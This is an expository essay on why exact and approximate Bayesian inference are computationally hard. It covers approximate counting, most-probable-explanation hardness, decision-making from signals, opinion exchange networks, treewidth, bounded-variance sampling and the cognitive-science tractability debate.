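The theorem shows that approximate inference is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that it is not much harder, though theorists believe exact inference is. Suppose an agent had a device that instantly answered any question in NP, such as whether a formula has a solution. According to *Beyond NP*, Fortnow's (2005) survey of Stockmeyer's work, a fast randomized algorithm could then approximate the number of solutions within a factor of 1 + 1/p(n), for any polynomial p.

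An agent can use a device that only answers "yes" or "no" to estimate how many solutions a formula has, by thinning out the solutions at random. The agent picks a random subset of the variables and adds the constraint that an odd number of them must be true or that an even number must be, choosing between the two by coin toss. Each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. If the formula has about a million solutions, about a thousand remain after ten such constraints, about one after twenty, and almost certainly none after thirty. At each stage the agent uses the device to check whether any solution is left. This shows roughly how many times the set can be halved before it is empty, and so roughly how large it was.

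This gives the count within a constant factor. Trevisan (2014), in *Notes for Lecture 6*, explains how to make the estimate more accurate. The method joins k copies of the formula with "and", giving each copy its own variables. If the original has t solutions, the combined formula has tᵏ. If an estimate of tᵏ is within a factor of 2, its k-th root estimates t within a factor of 2^(1/k). Seventy copies bring the error below 1%. The number of copies needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the method is fast for an error of 1% but not for the exponentially small error that an exact count would require.

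To apply this to a posterior, the agent can replace the weights in the numerator and denominator counts with fair coin flips. For example, a table entry of 3/8 becomes a condition met by three of the eight outcomes of three flips. If the agent approximates each count within a factor of 1 + ε, their ratio is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the posterior. So an agent that can solve NP problems can also do relative approximation, and vice versa.

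Exact counting appears to be much harder than approximate counting. Above NP is a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. A typical NP question is whether a solution exists. A typical question one level up is whether some move works against every possible reply, and each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Seinosuke Toda proved that an agent with a device for exact counting could quickly solve every problem in the hierarchy. Approximate counting is only in the third level. As Trevisan points out, approximate and exact counting therefore can't be equally hard unless the hierarchy collapses, meaning that its higher levels add nothing to the lower ones. If P equals NP, approximate inference is tractable, but nobody knows whether exact inference would be too.

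This conflicts with some secondary accounts. Huggins credits Roth with showing that relative approximation in Bayesian networks is #P-complete, which would make it as hard as exact counting. In the abstract, Roth claims only that approximating the number of solutions is intractable for most of the restricted formulas studied, and NP-hardness is enough to support that. The stronger claim can be right only if the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

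Roth's result also covers monotone formulas, and a standard construction shows how approximate counting can be NP-hard even for these. It starts from the earlier problem of finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends. Each user gets a variable that is true if the user is left out, and every two users who are not friends get the clause "A is left out or B is left out". Leaving everyone out satisfies the formula, and its solutions are exactly the groups of mutual friends. The construction then replaces each user with r copies who are friends with one another and with all copies of the original's friends. A group of s friends turns into (2ʳ − 1)ˢ groups, because any non-empty set of a member's copies can replace that member. If r is a little larger than the number of users, the largest groups account for so much of the total that an estimate within a factor of two is enough to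 determine their size, which is NP-hard to find.

Other counting problems become easy when an approximation is enough. Fortnow reports that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a fast randomized algorithm that approximates the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, using a Markov chain that converges quickly.

### Relaxations that stay hard

Practical programs relax the counting problem, usually on the assumption that a less demanding question takes less computation. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, tested that assumption for the relaxations in common use. They counted a relaxation as useful if a fast randomized algorithm could solve it with the help of an NP solver, because satisfiability solvers have become very good in practice. Approximating the count to within a relative error, with high probability, meets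 this standard, and counters built on random parity constraints have handled formulas with almost a million variables. If the guarantee must hold with certainty, the known method needs a solver for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and such solvers are much weaker in practice.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that counting the solutions of a formula with n variables to within 2^(n/2 − 2) is as hard as counting them exactly. The formula in the worked example, which has three variables and four solutions, shows how the proof works. With a new variable x, the formula "if x, then the original formula" has 12 solutions: the original four with x true, and all eight assignments with x false. Requiring both this formula and a copy of it on new variables to hold gives a formula with 8 variables and 12² = 144 solutions. The permitted error is now 2^(8/2 − 2) = 4, so an estimate must lie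 between 140 and 148. The square root of any such estimate rounds to 12, and subtracting the eight solutions with x false leaves the original four.

For a formula with 100 variables, the permitted error is about 280 trillion solutions, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. This is consistent with using 738 samples to estimate the share of assignments that are solutions to within 0.05, because that error is some fourteen orders of magnitude larger.

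Asking only whether a probability exceeds a threshold, such as whether a device's chance of failure is above one in a thousand, does not make inference tractable either. Repeated halving can recover an exact count from the answers to such questions, even when each answer is only right with high probability. The hard cases are those just above or below the threshold, where the answer depends on the last digits of the count.

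Chakraborty and colleagues propose leaving a gap in which either answer is acceptable. The algorithm must answer "yes" if the chance of failure is at least one in a thousand and "no" if it is at most, say, one in 5,000. As long as the lower limit is less than a quarter of the upper one, an agent with an NP solver can do this with a few queries. It adds enough random parity constraints to usually rule out every failure case if the risk is at the lower limit, asks the solver whether any failure case satisfies them all, and repeats this to make a mistake unlikely. The engineer often loses nothing by accepting the gap, because the two decisions have similar consequences when the risk is close to the threshold.

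Several of the papers that Chakraborty and colleagues criticize nonetheless reported large speed-ups. The critics suggest that the applications may not have needed the promised accuracy, or that the problems may have belonged to some easier class, and they leave it to further research to find out which.

### An approximately best explanation

A doctor looking for the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms could instead accept any explanation whose probability is within some factor of the best one. Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in *Approximating MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard and other theorems* (1998) that finding such an explanation is still NP-hard. ("MAP" is another name for the most probable explanation.) Cooper's network shows why, because once the agent has observed that Y is true, only solutions of the formula have a probability above zero. If the formula has any solutions,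 an explanation within any factor of the best, even a factor of a trillion, must be one of them.

Knowing the best explanation of earlier evidence may not help an agent explain new evidence either. Before the agent observes Y, all settings of the coins in this network are equally probable, so any of them is a most probable explanation. The single observation that Y is true makes finding a most probable explanation NP-hard.

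This argument, like the proof for posteriors, depends on probabilities of zero. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that an agent can efficiently approximate posteriors in networks whose probabilities all stay away from 0. But Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi report in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the most probable explanation in such networks remains NP-hard, both exactly and approximately.

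Part of the reason may be that an agent can estimate averages from samples much more easily than it can find the single most probable state. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each true with probability 0.6. From a few hundred samples, the agent can tell that each variable is more likely true than false. The most probable assignment sets them all to true, but its probability is only 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so the agent will almost certainly never see it in a sample. It can still find this assignment by choosing the more likely value of each variable, because the variables are independent. When variables interact, this method can fail, and the agent then has to search for the best assignment.

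## Can an agent choose well without knowing its posterior?

A doctor choosing between an antibiotic and an antiviral will give the antibiotic whether the probability of a bacterial infection is 70% or 95%. Agents often need only the right action, and the exact probability matters only near the point where the best action changes. Even when only the action matters, Liu (2026) found in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that, in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than ignoring the evidence. The exception Liu found is an agent that needs to do well only on average and faces few possible signals.

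### Knowing how a signal arises

Liu fixes a finite list of states of the world, a prior over them, a finite list of actions, and a positive utility for each combination of action and state, so only the evidence varies. The agent receives a signal, such as the result of a drug-safety test, and a complete description of the process behind it. The description is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that computes the signal from the true state and a string of fair coin flips. The agent sees neither the state nor the flips. It must pick an action in time polynomial in the combined length of the circuit's description and the signal.

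As with a Bayesian network, simulating the circuit is easy, but working backwards from the signal is harder. If the circuit uses r coins, then

P(signal | state) = (number of coin sequences that give this signal in this state) / 2ʳ

and the agent may have to count over 2ʳ sequences. The lists of states and actions never grow, so any difficulty must come from interpreting the signal.

Suppose the doctor's patient is equally likely to have a bacterial or a viral infection. The matching treatment has a utility of 3 and the other one a utility of 1. A doctor who ignores the test and always gives the antibiotic earns 3 or 1, which averages 2. How good that is depends on the guarantee required:

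- After every signal, the doctor's expected payoff must be at least a share c of what the best action would earn given that signal. Always giving the antibiotic guarantees only 1/3, because some signal might prove that the infection is viral.
- On average over all signals, weighted by how often they occur, the doctor must earn at least a share c of the best possible average. Always giving the antibiotic guarantees 2/3, since it earns 2 and nobody can earn more than 3.

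| Guarantee | Share reached by always giving the same treatment | Doing better with many possible signals | Doing better with two possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action after every signal | not reached | intractable | intractable |
| Share of the best payoff after every signal | 1/3 | intractable | intractable |
| Share of the best payoff on average | 2/3 | intractable | feasible by sampling |

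### Always choosing the best action

If one action is best in every state, the agent can take it without knowing its posterior. Liu proved that for every other decision, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds the best action unless P = PP. By the standards of the field, P ≠ PP is a safe assumption, since it follows from P ≠ NP.

The doctor's case shows why. Take any logical formula and let z be the share of assignments that satisfy it. The laboratory's circuit draws a random assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the test comes up positive with probability 3/4 for a bacterial infection and 1/4 for a viral one. If it doesn't, the two probabilities swap. Overall, a bacterial infection gives a positive result with probability 1/4 + z/2 and a viral one with probability 3/4 − z/2. These add up to 1 and the prior is even, so

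P(bacterial | positive) = 1/4 + z/2

The antibiotic is the better treatment exactly when z is above 1/2. To choose correctly, the doctor has to decide whether most assignments satisfy the formula, which is a PP-complete problem. (Liu's version adds a few coins to rule out ties.)

However, like Cooper's theorem, this one relies on near ties. If a formula with 50 variables is satisfied by just one more than half of its possible assignments, choosing the wrong treatment lowers expected utility by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

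### A guarantee after every signal

Suppose the doctor must guarantee at least 34% of the best achievable payoff after every signal. The doctor only has to avoid giving the antibiotic when the probability of a bacterial infection is below about 0.75%, and avoid giving the antiviral when the probability of a viral infection is that low. Yet Liu proved that unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can do this for every circuit. The doctor can guarantee 1/3 without reading the test, but guaranteeing any larger share is intractable. For other decisions, the threshold is the largest share that a single fixed action guarantees in every state.

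The proof uses the doctor's choices to solve satisfiability one variable at a time, as the proof for approximate posteriors did with crude estimates:

1. Split a formula into two, one with x₁ set to true and the other with x₁ set to false.
2. Build a circuit that draws random values for the remaining variables. For a bacterial infection the test is positive if these values satisfy the first formula, and for a viral infection it is positive if they satisfy the second.
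3. Ask which treatment the doctor would give after a positive result. Suppose it is the antibiotic. If only the second formula had solutions, a positive result would prove that the infection was viral, and the antibiotic would earn 1 out of a possible 3. That would break the promise. So if the original formula has any solution, it has one with x₁ true, and it is safe to drop the second formula.
4. Repeat this for the remaining variables, then check the assignment that is left.

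Mistakes here can be as bad as possible, because a positive result may make one of the infections certain, but they can also be extremely rare. If the formula has 51 variables and a single solution, the first test comes up positive with probability 2⁻⁵¹, and a doctor who always misread a positive result would lose less than 10⁻¹⁵ on average. The circuit has only two possible signals, but the problem is still hard because the guarantee requires the doctor to choose well after each one, however unlikely it is.

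Randomizing helps a little. A doctor who picks a treatment by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff of 2 for either infection, which guarantees at least 2/3 of the best possible expected payoff after every signal, even if the doctor ignores the signals. Guaranteeing more than 2/3 is still hard unless RP = NP. Randomizing doesn't help an agent choose the exactly best action, because every action it might take would have to be a best one.

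### Good choices on average

A doctor who sees thousands of patients may reasonably disregard a signal that occurs once in 2⁵¹ cases. But a circuit can also spread its output over exponentially many signals, none of which matters much alone. Liu proved that, unless BPP = SZK, no fast algorithm for such circuits can guarantee a larger share of the best average payoff than a fixed action does. This holds even if the algorithm is randomized and only has to reach its target with some fixed probability.

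SZK stands for "statistical zero knowledge", a type of cryptographic proof, but Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan gave the class a simpler definition. Aaronson's thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, explains that a problem is in SZK if it reduces to deciding whether two probability distributions, each generated by a given circuit, are close together or far apart. One example is deciding whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their nodes. One circuit randomly renames the nodes of the first graph, and another does the same for the second. If the graphs match, the circuits produce identical distributions, and otherwise they have no output in common.

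To see the connection with choosing, suppose the laboratory's report is a random output of the first circuit if the infection is bacterial and of the second if it is viral. If the distributions barely overlap, the report almost reveals the infection, and the best average payoff is close to 3. A doctor who guarantees 70% of that earns about 2.1. If the distributions are nearly identical, the report is worthless and no doctor can average much more than 2. A few thousand simulated patients are enough to distinguish 2.1 from 2, so the doctor's average payoff reveals whether the distributions are close or far apart. (A standard preliminary step turns moderately close or distant distributions into nearly identical or nearly disjoint ones.)

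The result for averages is somewhat less secure than the result for guarantees after every signal, because it assumes BPP ≠ SZK, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. SZK cannot contain any NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so its problems are probably easier than the hardest ones in NP. Still, Bouland, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* that several cryptosystems depend on the hardness of problems in SZK, including approximate versions of finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions). They also proved that algorithms which treat the circuits as black boxes cannot solve all of SZK quickly, even if they can use the extremely thin majorities that PP allows.

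### When few signals are possible

If there are few possible signals, a simple method performs well on average. The agent simulates the circuit N times in each state and counts how often each signal appears. When the real signal arrives, the agent uses these counts in place of the true likelihoods and picks the action with the highest estimated payoff. The doctor would treat for whichever infection produced the observed signal more often in the simulations. If the signal never appeared, the agent takes a default action.

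Let K be the number of possible signals and A the number of actions. Let U be the largest utility, V the average payoff of the best fixed action, and C the sum of the squared prior probabilities. Liu showed that the agent reaches a share c of the best average payoff, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if

N ≥ 2U²C / ((1 − c)² V²) × (K ln A + ln(2/δ))

For the doctor, U = 3, V = 2, C = 1/2 and A = 2. To reach 90% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence, the doctor needs 1,142 simulated patients per infection if the test has two possible results, and about 157,000 if it has a thousand. A record of 50 yes-or-no findings allows 2⁵⁰ possible signals, which raises the bound to about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. Liu also proved that in a similar case with two states, no method that learns only from samples drawn in advance can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. A method that inspects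 the circuit might still do better on particular circuits.

The doctor could avoid this problem by simplifying the evidence. If the doctor looks only at how many of the 50 findings are present, there are 51 possible signals, and about 8,800 simulated patients are enough. But the guarantee is then relative to the best decision rule that uses only this count, and the count may leave out whatever distinguishes the two infections.

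Sampling also can't give a guarantee after every signal, since the simulations would almost certainly miss a result that occurs once in 2⁵¹ cases. It can't fully guarantee good average performance either, because there is a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Whether a deterministic algorithm can guarantee good average performance with few signals is an open question, though Liu expects that one can.

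All of Liu's hardness results, even those about average payoffs, concern the worst case over circuits, and Liu stresses that particular circuits may have a structure that makes their signals easy to interpret. (Someone might also design a circuit to be hard to interpret, which Liu suggests as a topic for further work.)

### Learning from other people's choices

Liu's circuits can be completely artificial. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, studied a more natural source of evidence: what other people do. In their model, each agent in a network receives a private signal about which of two states holds. In every round, all agents announce the state they consider more likely, see their neighbors' announcements and update their beliefs. The paper's examples are jury deliberations and the papal conclave. All agents are honest and rational, and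 they know the network and the probabilities of the signals.

The first two rounds are easy because the initial announcements reveal the neighbors' private signals, which are independent given the state, so each agent can add up the evidence. From then on, different agents' announcements can depend on the same signals. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each receive a signal of 1 with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0. Dan sees the announcements of Ann and Bob, and Eve sees those of Bob and Cat. If Dan sees a 1 and a 0, state 1 is slightly more likely (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 against 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), so he announces 1 unless both signals were 0, and Eve follows the same rule.

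If an observer sees only Dan and Eve, and hears both announce 1, the probability of state 1 is 58%. Treating the announcements as independent gives 61%, which is too high because both may be due to Bob. The correct figure comes from adding up the probabilities of the five combinations of private signals, out of eight, that fit the announcements. With n people in place of Ann, Bob and Cat, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

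Hązła and colleagues proved that the observer's choice is already NP-hard in the third round. When everyone in the middle layer announces 1, each of them has seen at least one signal of 1. The people who received a 1 therefore form a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every edge. More signals of 1 favor state 1, so the observer needs to know how large these covers must be. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cover of at most 85% of the nodes from graphs in which every cover contains at least 99.9%. In the second case, almost everyone must have received a 1. The observer also sees one other agent directly, whose evidence for state 0 outweighs the signals in the first case but not in the second.

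The observer should then be almost certain of state 0 in one case and of state 1 in the other, so near ties don't cause the difficulty. Having the agents announce their exact posteriors doesn't help, because a similar proof covers that version.

Later rounds can be harder still. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) shows that the choice is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Every two additional rounds can add another alternation of "there is" and "for every", because the observer has to interpret agents who have themselves solved hard problems. The paper connects this result to Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different posteriors. Honest people often do disagree, and the paper suggests that one reason may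 be that the reasoning needed to reach agreement is intractable.

Their results give only limited support to this suggestion, because they too concern the worst case. Hązła and colleagues note that the hard cases require specific networks and private signals whose combined probability is exponentially small. They leave open whether any network makes the problem hard for signals that occur with noticeable probability. They also found networks in which the observer's choice is tractable, such as those in which every agent directly sees everyone who influences the people it sees. If the observer could also see Ann, Bob and Cat, it would know their signals after the first round, and Dan's and Eve's announcements would add nothing.

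## Which models allow fast inference?

A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, in which each variable depends only on the one before it, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. An agent can still compute the probability of the last variable exactly with a few thousand additions and multiplications. It multiplies the probability tables for x₁ and x₂ and sums over x₁, which leaves the two probabilities of x₂. It then repeats this step with x₂ and x₃, and so on down the chain.

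The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby concern algorithms that must accept every network, so they don't rule out fast inference on large classes of networks. Researchers have found two main kinds of network that allow it. The first kind has a graph that is close to a tree, and the second has no conditional probability table that is close to deterministic and only a few variables that the agent has observed.

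### Removing one variable at a time

Variable elimination extends the method for chains to any Bayesian network. The agent first deletes the table rows that disagree with the evidence. It then removes the variables it isn't asking about, one by one. To remove a variable, the agent multiplies all the tables that contain that variable and sums the product over the variable's values. The result is a new table over the other variables in those tables.

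The order in which the agent removes variables can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose one disease influences 20 symptoms, none of them observed. If the agent removes the disease first, it has to combine all 21 tables, and the resulting table covers 20 symptoms and has about a million entries. If it removes the symptoms first, no table ever covers more than two variables.

Treewidth depends on a graph that links any two variables that share a table, which means linking each node to its parents and the parents to one another. Whenever the agent removes a variable, it links all the remaining neighbors of that variable to each other. Each order of removal has a width, which is the largest number of neighbors any variable has when the agent removes it. The treewidth is the smallest width of any order. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2.

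Removing a binary variable with w neighbors takes a table with 2^(w+1) entries. For 1,000 binary variables and a treewidth of 10, that comes to at most 1,000 × 2¹¹, or about 2 million entries. For a treewidth of 100 it is about 2.5 × 10³³. The number of values per variable matters too, because it replaces the 2 in this formula. With ten values each and a treewidth of 10, the tables have up to 10¹⁴ entries in total. (Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but a mediocre order costs the agent only time and not accuracy.)

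People who build networks often give each variable only a few parents, which helps keep treewidth down but doesn't guarantee that it will be low. In a square grid with 100 variables on each side, where each variable depends on the one above it and the one to its left, no variable has more than two parents, but the treewidth is at least 100. Cooper's network has at most three parents per variable. In the 600-disease network, general exact methods would need a table over about 150 variables for the median clinical case, with more than 10⁴⁵ entries.

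### Is small treewidth necessary?

*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proved that no exact method for arbitrary networks can be fast when the treewidth is large, but the proof relies on an assumption that has since turned out to be false.

Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that certain pairs of variables take only permitted combinations. An example is coloring a map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Each variable becomes a node whose values are all equally likely, and each constraint becomes a node that is true for the permitted combinations. AND nodes then combine the constraint nodes, as in Cooper's reduction. Some arrangements of the AND nodes could link distant parts of the graph and greatly raise the treewidth,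 so the construction arranges them along the tree-like structure of the original problem, which adds at most three to the treewidth.

Dániel Marx had already shown that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the time needed to solve constraint satisfaction problems on a graph of treewidth w is the size of the problem raised to a power that grows at least about as fast as w / log w. The hypothesis states that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per clause can be satisfied takes at least cⁿ steps, for some constant c above 1. Because the reduction preserves treewidth, the same bound would apply to inference, and variable elimination would be close to the best possible method.

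OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm, published in October 2026, is faster than the hypothesis allows, so the theorem no longer rules anything out, though it is still valid as an implication.

Part of the conclusion follows from P ≠ NP alone. Cooper's network for a small formula can be embedded in a much larger network whose other nodes are independent coin flips. Exact inference is therefore NP-hard even for networks whose treewidth is at most the cube root, or the tenth root, of the number of nodes. With n binary variables, a treewidth of log₂ n still allows polynomial-time inference, since 2^(log₂ n) is just n. For treewidths in between, such as (log₂ n)², variable elimination takes longer than any polynomial but far less than exponential time, and NP-hardness gives no lower bound. The theorem needed the stronger hypothesis to cover these cases.

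Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) later classified the difficulty of inference without relying on the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, they studied how the difficulty grows with the number of variables when each can have many values. They proved that inference, with the number of variables as the parameter, is complete for a class they named W[1]PP, which is related to W[1] as PP is to NP. Theorists expect the exponent in the running time for the hardest problems in W[1] to keep growing with the parameter.

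Even with its assumption, the 2010 theorem covered only algorithms that accept arbitrary networks, and Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether special structure could make some networks of large treewidth easy. Some structures clearly do. Each clause in Cooper's network is true if at least one of three conditions holds. Suppose each clause is replaced with the condition that an odd number of three coins landed heads. The graph and its treewidth stay the same, but the evidence that all these conditions hold is now a set of linear equations, and the agent can compute any posterior by solving them with ordinary elimination. Absent findings in the 600-disease network are also easy to handle, because their tables allow the sum to split into smaller sums however densely connected the graph is.

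### Sampling with a guarantee

For a sampler, the probabilities in the tables matter more than the shape of the graph. Likelihood weighting, for example, fails when a few rarely drawn states carry nearly all the weight. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a condition that limits how unequal the weights can be.

Each value of a node has a highest and a lowest probability in the node's table. The local variance bound is the largest ratio of the two anywhere in the network. The medical test that is positive for 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones has a ratio of 10 for a positive result and 9.1 for a negative one, so its bound is 10. Small probabilities do not by themselves make the bound large, as Huggins points out. If a complication occurs in one patient in a million or in three in a million, depending on the treatment, the ratio is only 3. The clause nodes in Cooper's network are true with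 probability 1 or 0, which makes the ratio infinite.

A sample's weight is the product of one factor per evidence node. If the largest possible factor at each node is 3 times the smallest, the heaviest sample can weigh up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as much as the lightest with ten evidence nodes, and about 7 × 10²³ times as much with 50. An agent could draw millions of light samples before drawing one that outweighs all of them together.

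Dagum and Luby's method, the bounded-variance algorithm, is a variant of likelihood weighting. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, a paper first presented in 1996, set out the steps:

1. To estimate P(e), the agent fixes the evidence nodes and samples the rest. To estimate P(h, e), it does the same with the hypothesis fixed as well, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare hypothesis to come up by chance.
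2. It divides each weight by the largest value the weight could possibly have, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
3. It keeps sampling until the scores add up to a preset total. For a relative error of 5% with 95% confidence in each estimate, the total is about 4,450.
4. It multiplies the average score by the largest possible weight to get each probability, and divides P(h, e) by P(e).

The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many samples it will need. If the average score is 0.1, it stops after about 44,500 samples. If the scores are tiny, the running total hardly grows, and the agent can tell that the problem is too hard for this method.

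In the worst case every score is as low as the tables permit. With Γ for the local variance bound and k for the number of evidence and hypothesis nodes together, Pradhan and Dagum give this limit on the number of samples:

N ≤ (4Γᵏ / ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For Γ = 3, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, the limit is 87 million samples for k = 10 and about 10²⁷ for k = 50. So the method has a polynomial guarantee if the number of observed variables stays fixed as the network grows, but not if that number also keeps growing. Short accounts of the result, including the abstract of Dagum and Luby's paper, mention only the condition on the tables. Kwisthout lists both conditions and reports that Dagum and Luby also proved that, without a limit on the evidence, even absolute approximation is intractable for every ratio above 1.

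The reason is that many weak observations can together be decisive. For example, suppose a formula has 100 variables, each a fair coin, and every clause has 200 evidence nodes. Each node is true with probability 0.6 if the coins satisfy the clause and 0.4 if they don't, a ratio of 1.5. If the agent observes that all the nodes are true, an assignment that violates even one clause is less probable than a solution by a factor of at least 1.5²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵. There are only about 10³⁰ assignments, so if the formula has a solution, the solutions share almost all of the posterior probability. The agent can then find one, variable by variable, using estimates with an error of up to 0.49, as in the proof of Dagum and Luby's 1993 theorem.

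Huggins attributes the hardness of inference to determinism. This is right when there is little evidence, because a single observation can exclude nearly every state only if some conditional probability table is almost deterministic. But with enough noisy observations, an agent can face the same problem in a network where every probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The worst-case limit on the number of samples is often far higher than the number needed. Pradhan and Dagum tested the algorithm on 65 simulated cases, with an average of 34.5 observations each, in a 146-node medical network simple enough to compute the exact answers for comparison. Even with a ratio of only 2, the limit would be more than 10¹⁴ samples. The algorithm, with a cap on the length of each run, used about 80,000 samples on average, and its mean relative error was 2.1%. Ordinary likelihood weighting was off by an average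 of 16.7% after 100,000 samples.

Dagum and Luby also constructed a deterministic version, which replaces the random draws with pseudorandom ones. It runs in time 2^((log n)^d), where d grows in proportion to the network's depth. This grows more slowly than an exponential but, for d above 1, faster than any polynomial.

### Weak tables and the best explanation

Abdelbar and co-authors proved that the most probable explanation remains NP-hard to find or approximate even when all probabilities in the tables stay away from 0. A simple network shows why finding it is hard, even with no evidence. Each variable of a formula is a fair coin, and each clause is a node that is true with probability 0.7 if the coins satisfy it and 0.4 if they don't. In the most probable state, a satisfied clause contributes a factor of 0.7 (for being true) and a violated one a factor of 0.6 (for being false). That state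 therefore satisfies as many clauses as possible, so finding it is NP-hard. But a few hundred samples from the same network are enough to estimate the probability of any single node to within 0.05.

An explanation is easier to find if it is much more probable than the alternatives. Kwisthout (2015) describes the search for the best explanation of some of the variables as tractable if the treewidth is small, each variable has few values, and the best explanation has high probability. For example, if that probability is above 1/2, each value in the explanation also has a posterior above 1/2, so the agent can find the explanation by choosing the most probable value of each variable separately.

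### What has to be small

Kwisthout's paper of 2016 brings together the known conditions for approximation, which differ from those for exact inference.

| What has to be small | What the agent can then compute quickly | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Treewidth and number of values per variable | exact posterior | variable elimination |
| Rarity of the evidence | posterior within a fixed distance | rejection sampling |
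| Local variance bound and number of evidence nodes | posterior within a fixed factor | bounded-variance algorithm |
| Dependence value | posterior within a fixed factor | Dagum and Chavez's sampling scheme |

The dependence value is like the local variance bound, except that it multiplies the ratios of all the nodes instead of taking the largest, and it uses the ratios given the evidence. This makes the condition demanding, since a hundred nodes with a ratio of 1.1 each already give a value of about 13,800. An agent also can't normally check the condition beforehand, because doing so requires the posteriors it is trying to estimate.

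Kwisthout also lists the condition that the posterior probability isn't small, since a few samples then give a good relative approximation. This works only if the agent can draw samples from the posterior. In the network used to prove that approximation is hard, the posterior of the node Y is 0 if a formula has no solution and above 0.999 if it has one. If we add a node that is always true when Y is true and true half the time when Y is false, its posterior is 1/2 when the formula has no solution and above 0.999 when it has one. This posterior is never small, but telling the two cases apart is still NP-hard.

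The conditions for exact inference and for sampling cover quite different networks. If a model tracks a patient's temperature over 1,000 hours, with a noisy reading every hour, its graph is a tree and variable elimination handles it easily. But with 1,000 evidence nodes, the guarantee for the bounded-variance algorithm is useless. In a densely connected network of 1,000 variables with a ratio of 3 and five observations, variable elimination is infeasible if the treewidth is in the hundreds, but about a million samples give a relative error of 10% in each of the two probabilities the agent needs.

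### The dispute over minds

People recognize objects, understand sentences and guess one another's intentions in about a second, and cognitive scientists have modeled these abilities as Bayesian inference with considerable success. Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a "tractability paradox" in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*: people make these inferences in complicated everyday situations, but the models could compute them in a realistic time only for toy problems. Nick Chater, Adam Sanborn and other proponents of the models have replied that the brain only approximates the Bayesian answer, for instance by sampling or using heuristics.

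Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximation is intractable in general too. Their main example is the most probable explanation, which many models of vision, language and social understanding use. Finding it is NP-hard even approximately, and so is finding any explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the threshold. Modelers often find that their sampling algorithms run fast and perform well. Kwisthout et al. attribute this to inputs for which the problem happens to be tractable, such as networks of small treewidth. An exact algorithm would also be fast on such networks, so the speed comes from the restriction on the inputs rather than from approximation.

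Chater and Mike Oaksford have a more fundamental answer, which van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) quote at length in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*. Birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, so the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations doesn't stop them. Similarly, they argue, a Bayesian model describes the best behavior in a given environment, and people behave roughly as if they had calculated it. On this view, the function that the model defines is "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment", so a hardness theorem about it concerns a calculation that people don't perform. Economists use the same defense when they model consumers as maximizing utility.

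Van Rooij and colleagues reply that something in the brain must still produce the behavior. If people's responses match an intractable function on all inputs, then some process computes that function, whether or not the process is conscious or resembles probability theory. NP-hardness applies to neural networks as much as to calculations with pencil and paper. There is also no good evidence that physical processes get around it. Claims that soap films quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, an NP-hard problem, have not held up.

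Evolution or childhood learning might have done the hard computation in advance. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the first, evolution may have settled which function is best for an animal to compute, but the animal still has to compute it for each new input. In the second, evolution or learning may have stored the answers. That would avoid the problem, but people can understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never heard, and no store could contain an answer for each.

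The remaining possibility is that people use heuristics that only sometimes give the Bayesian answer. Van Rooij and colleagues see this as inconsistent with a Bayesian theory, because the heuristic and the Bayesian function predict different behavior where their outputs differ, so data that confirm one count against the other. If the heuristic is right, the function it computes should replace the Bayesian one in the theory.

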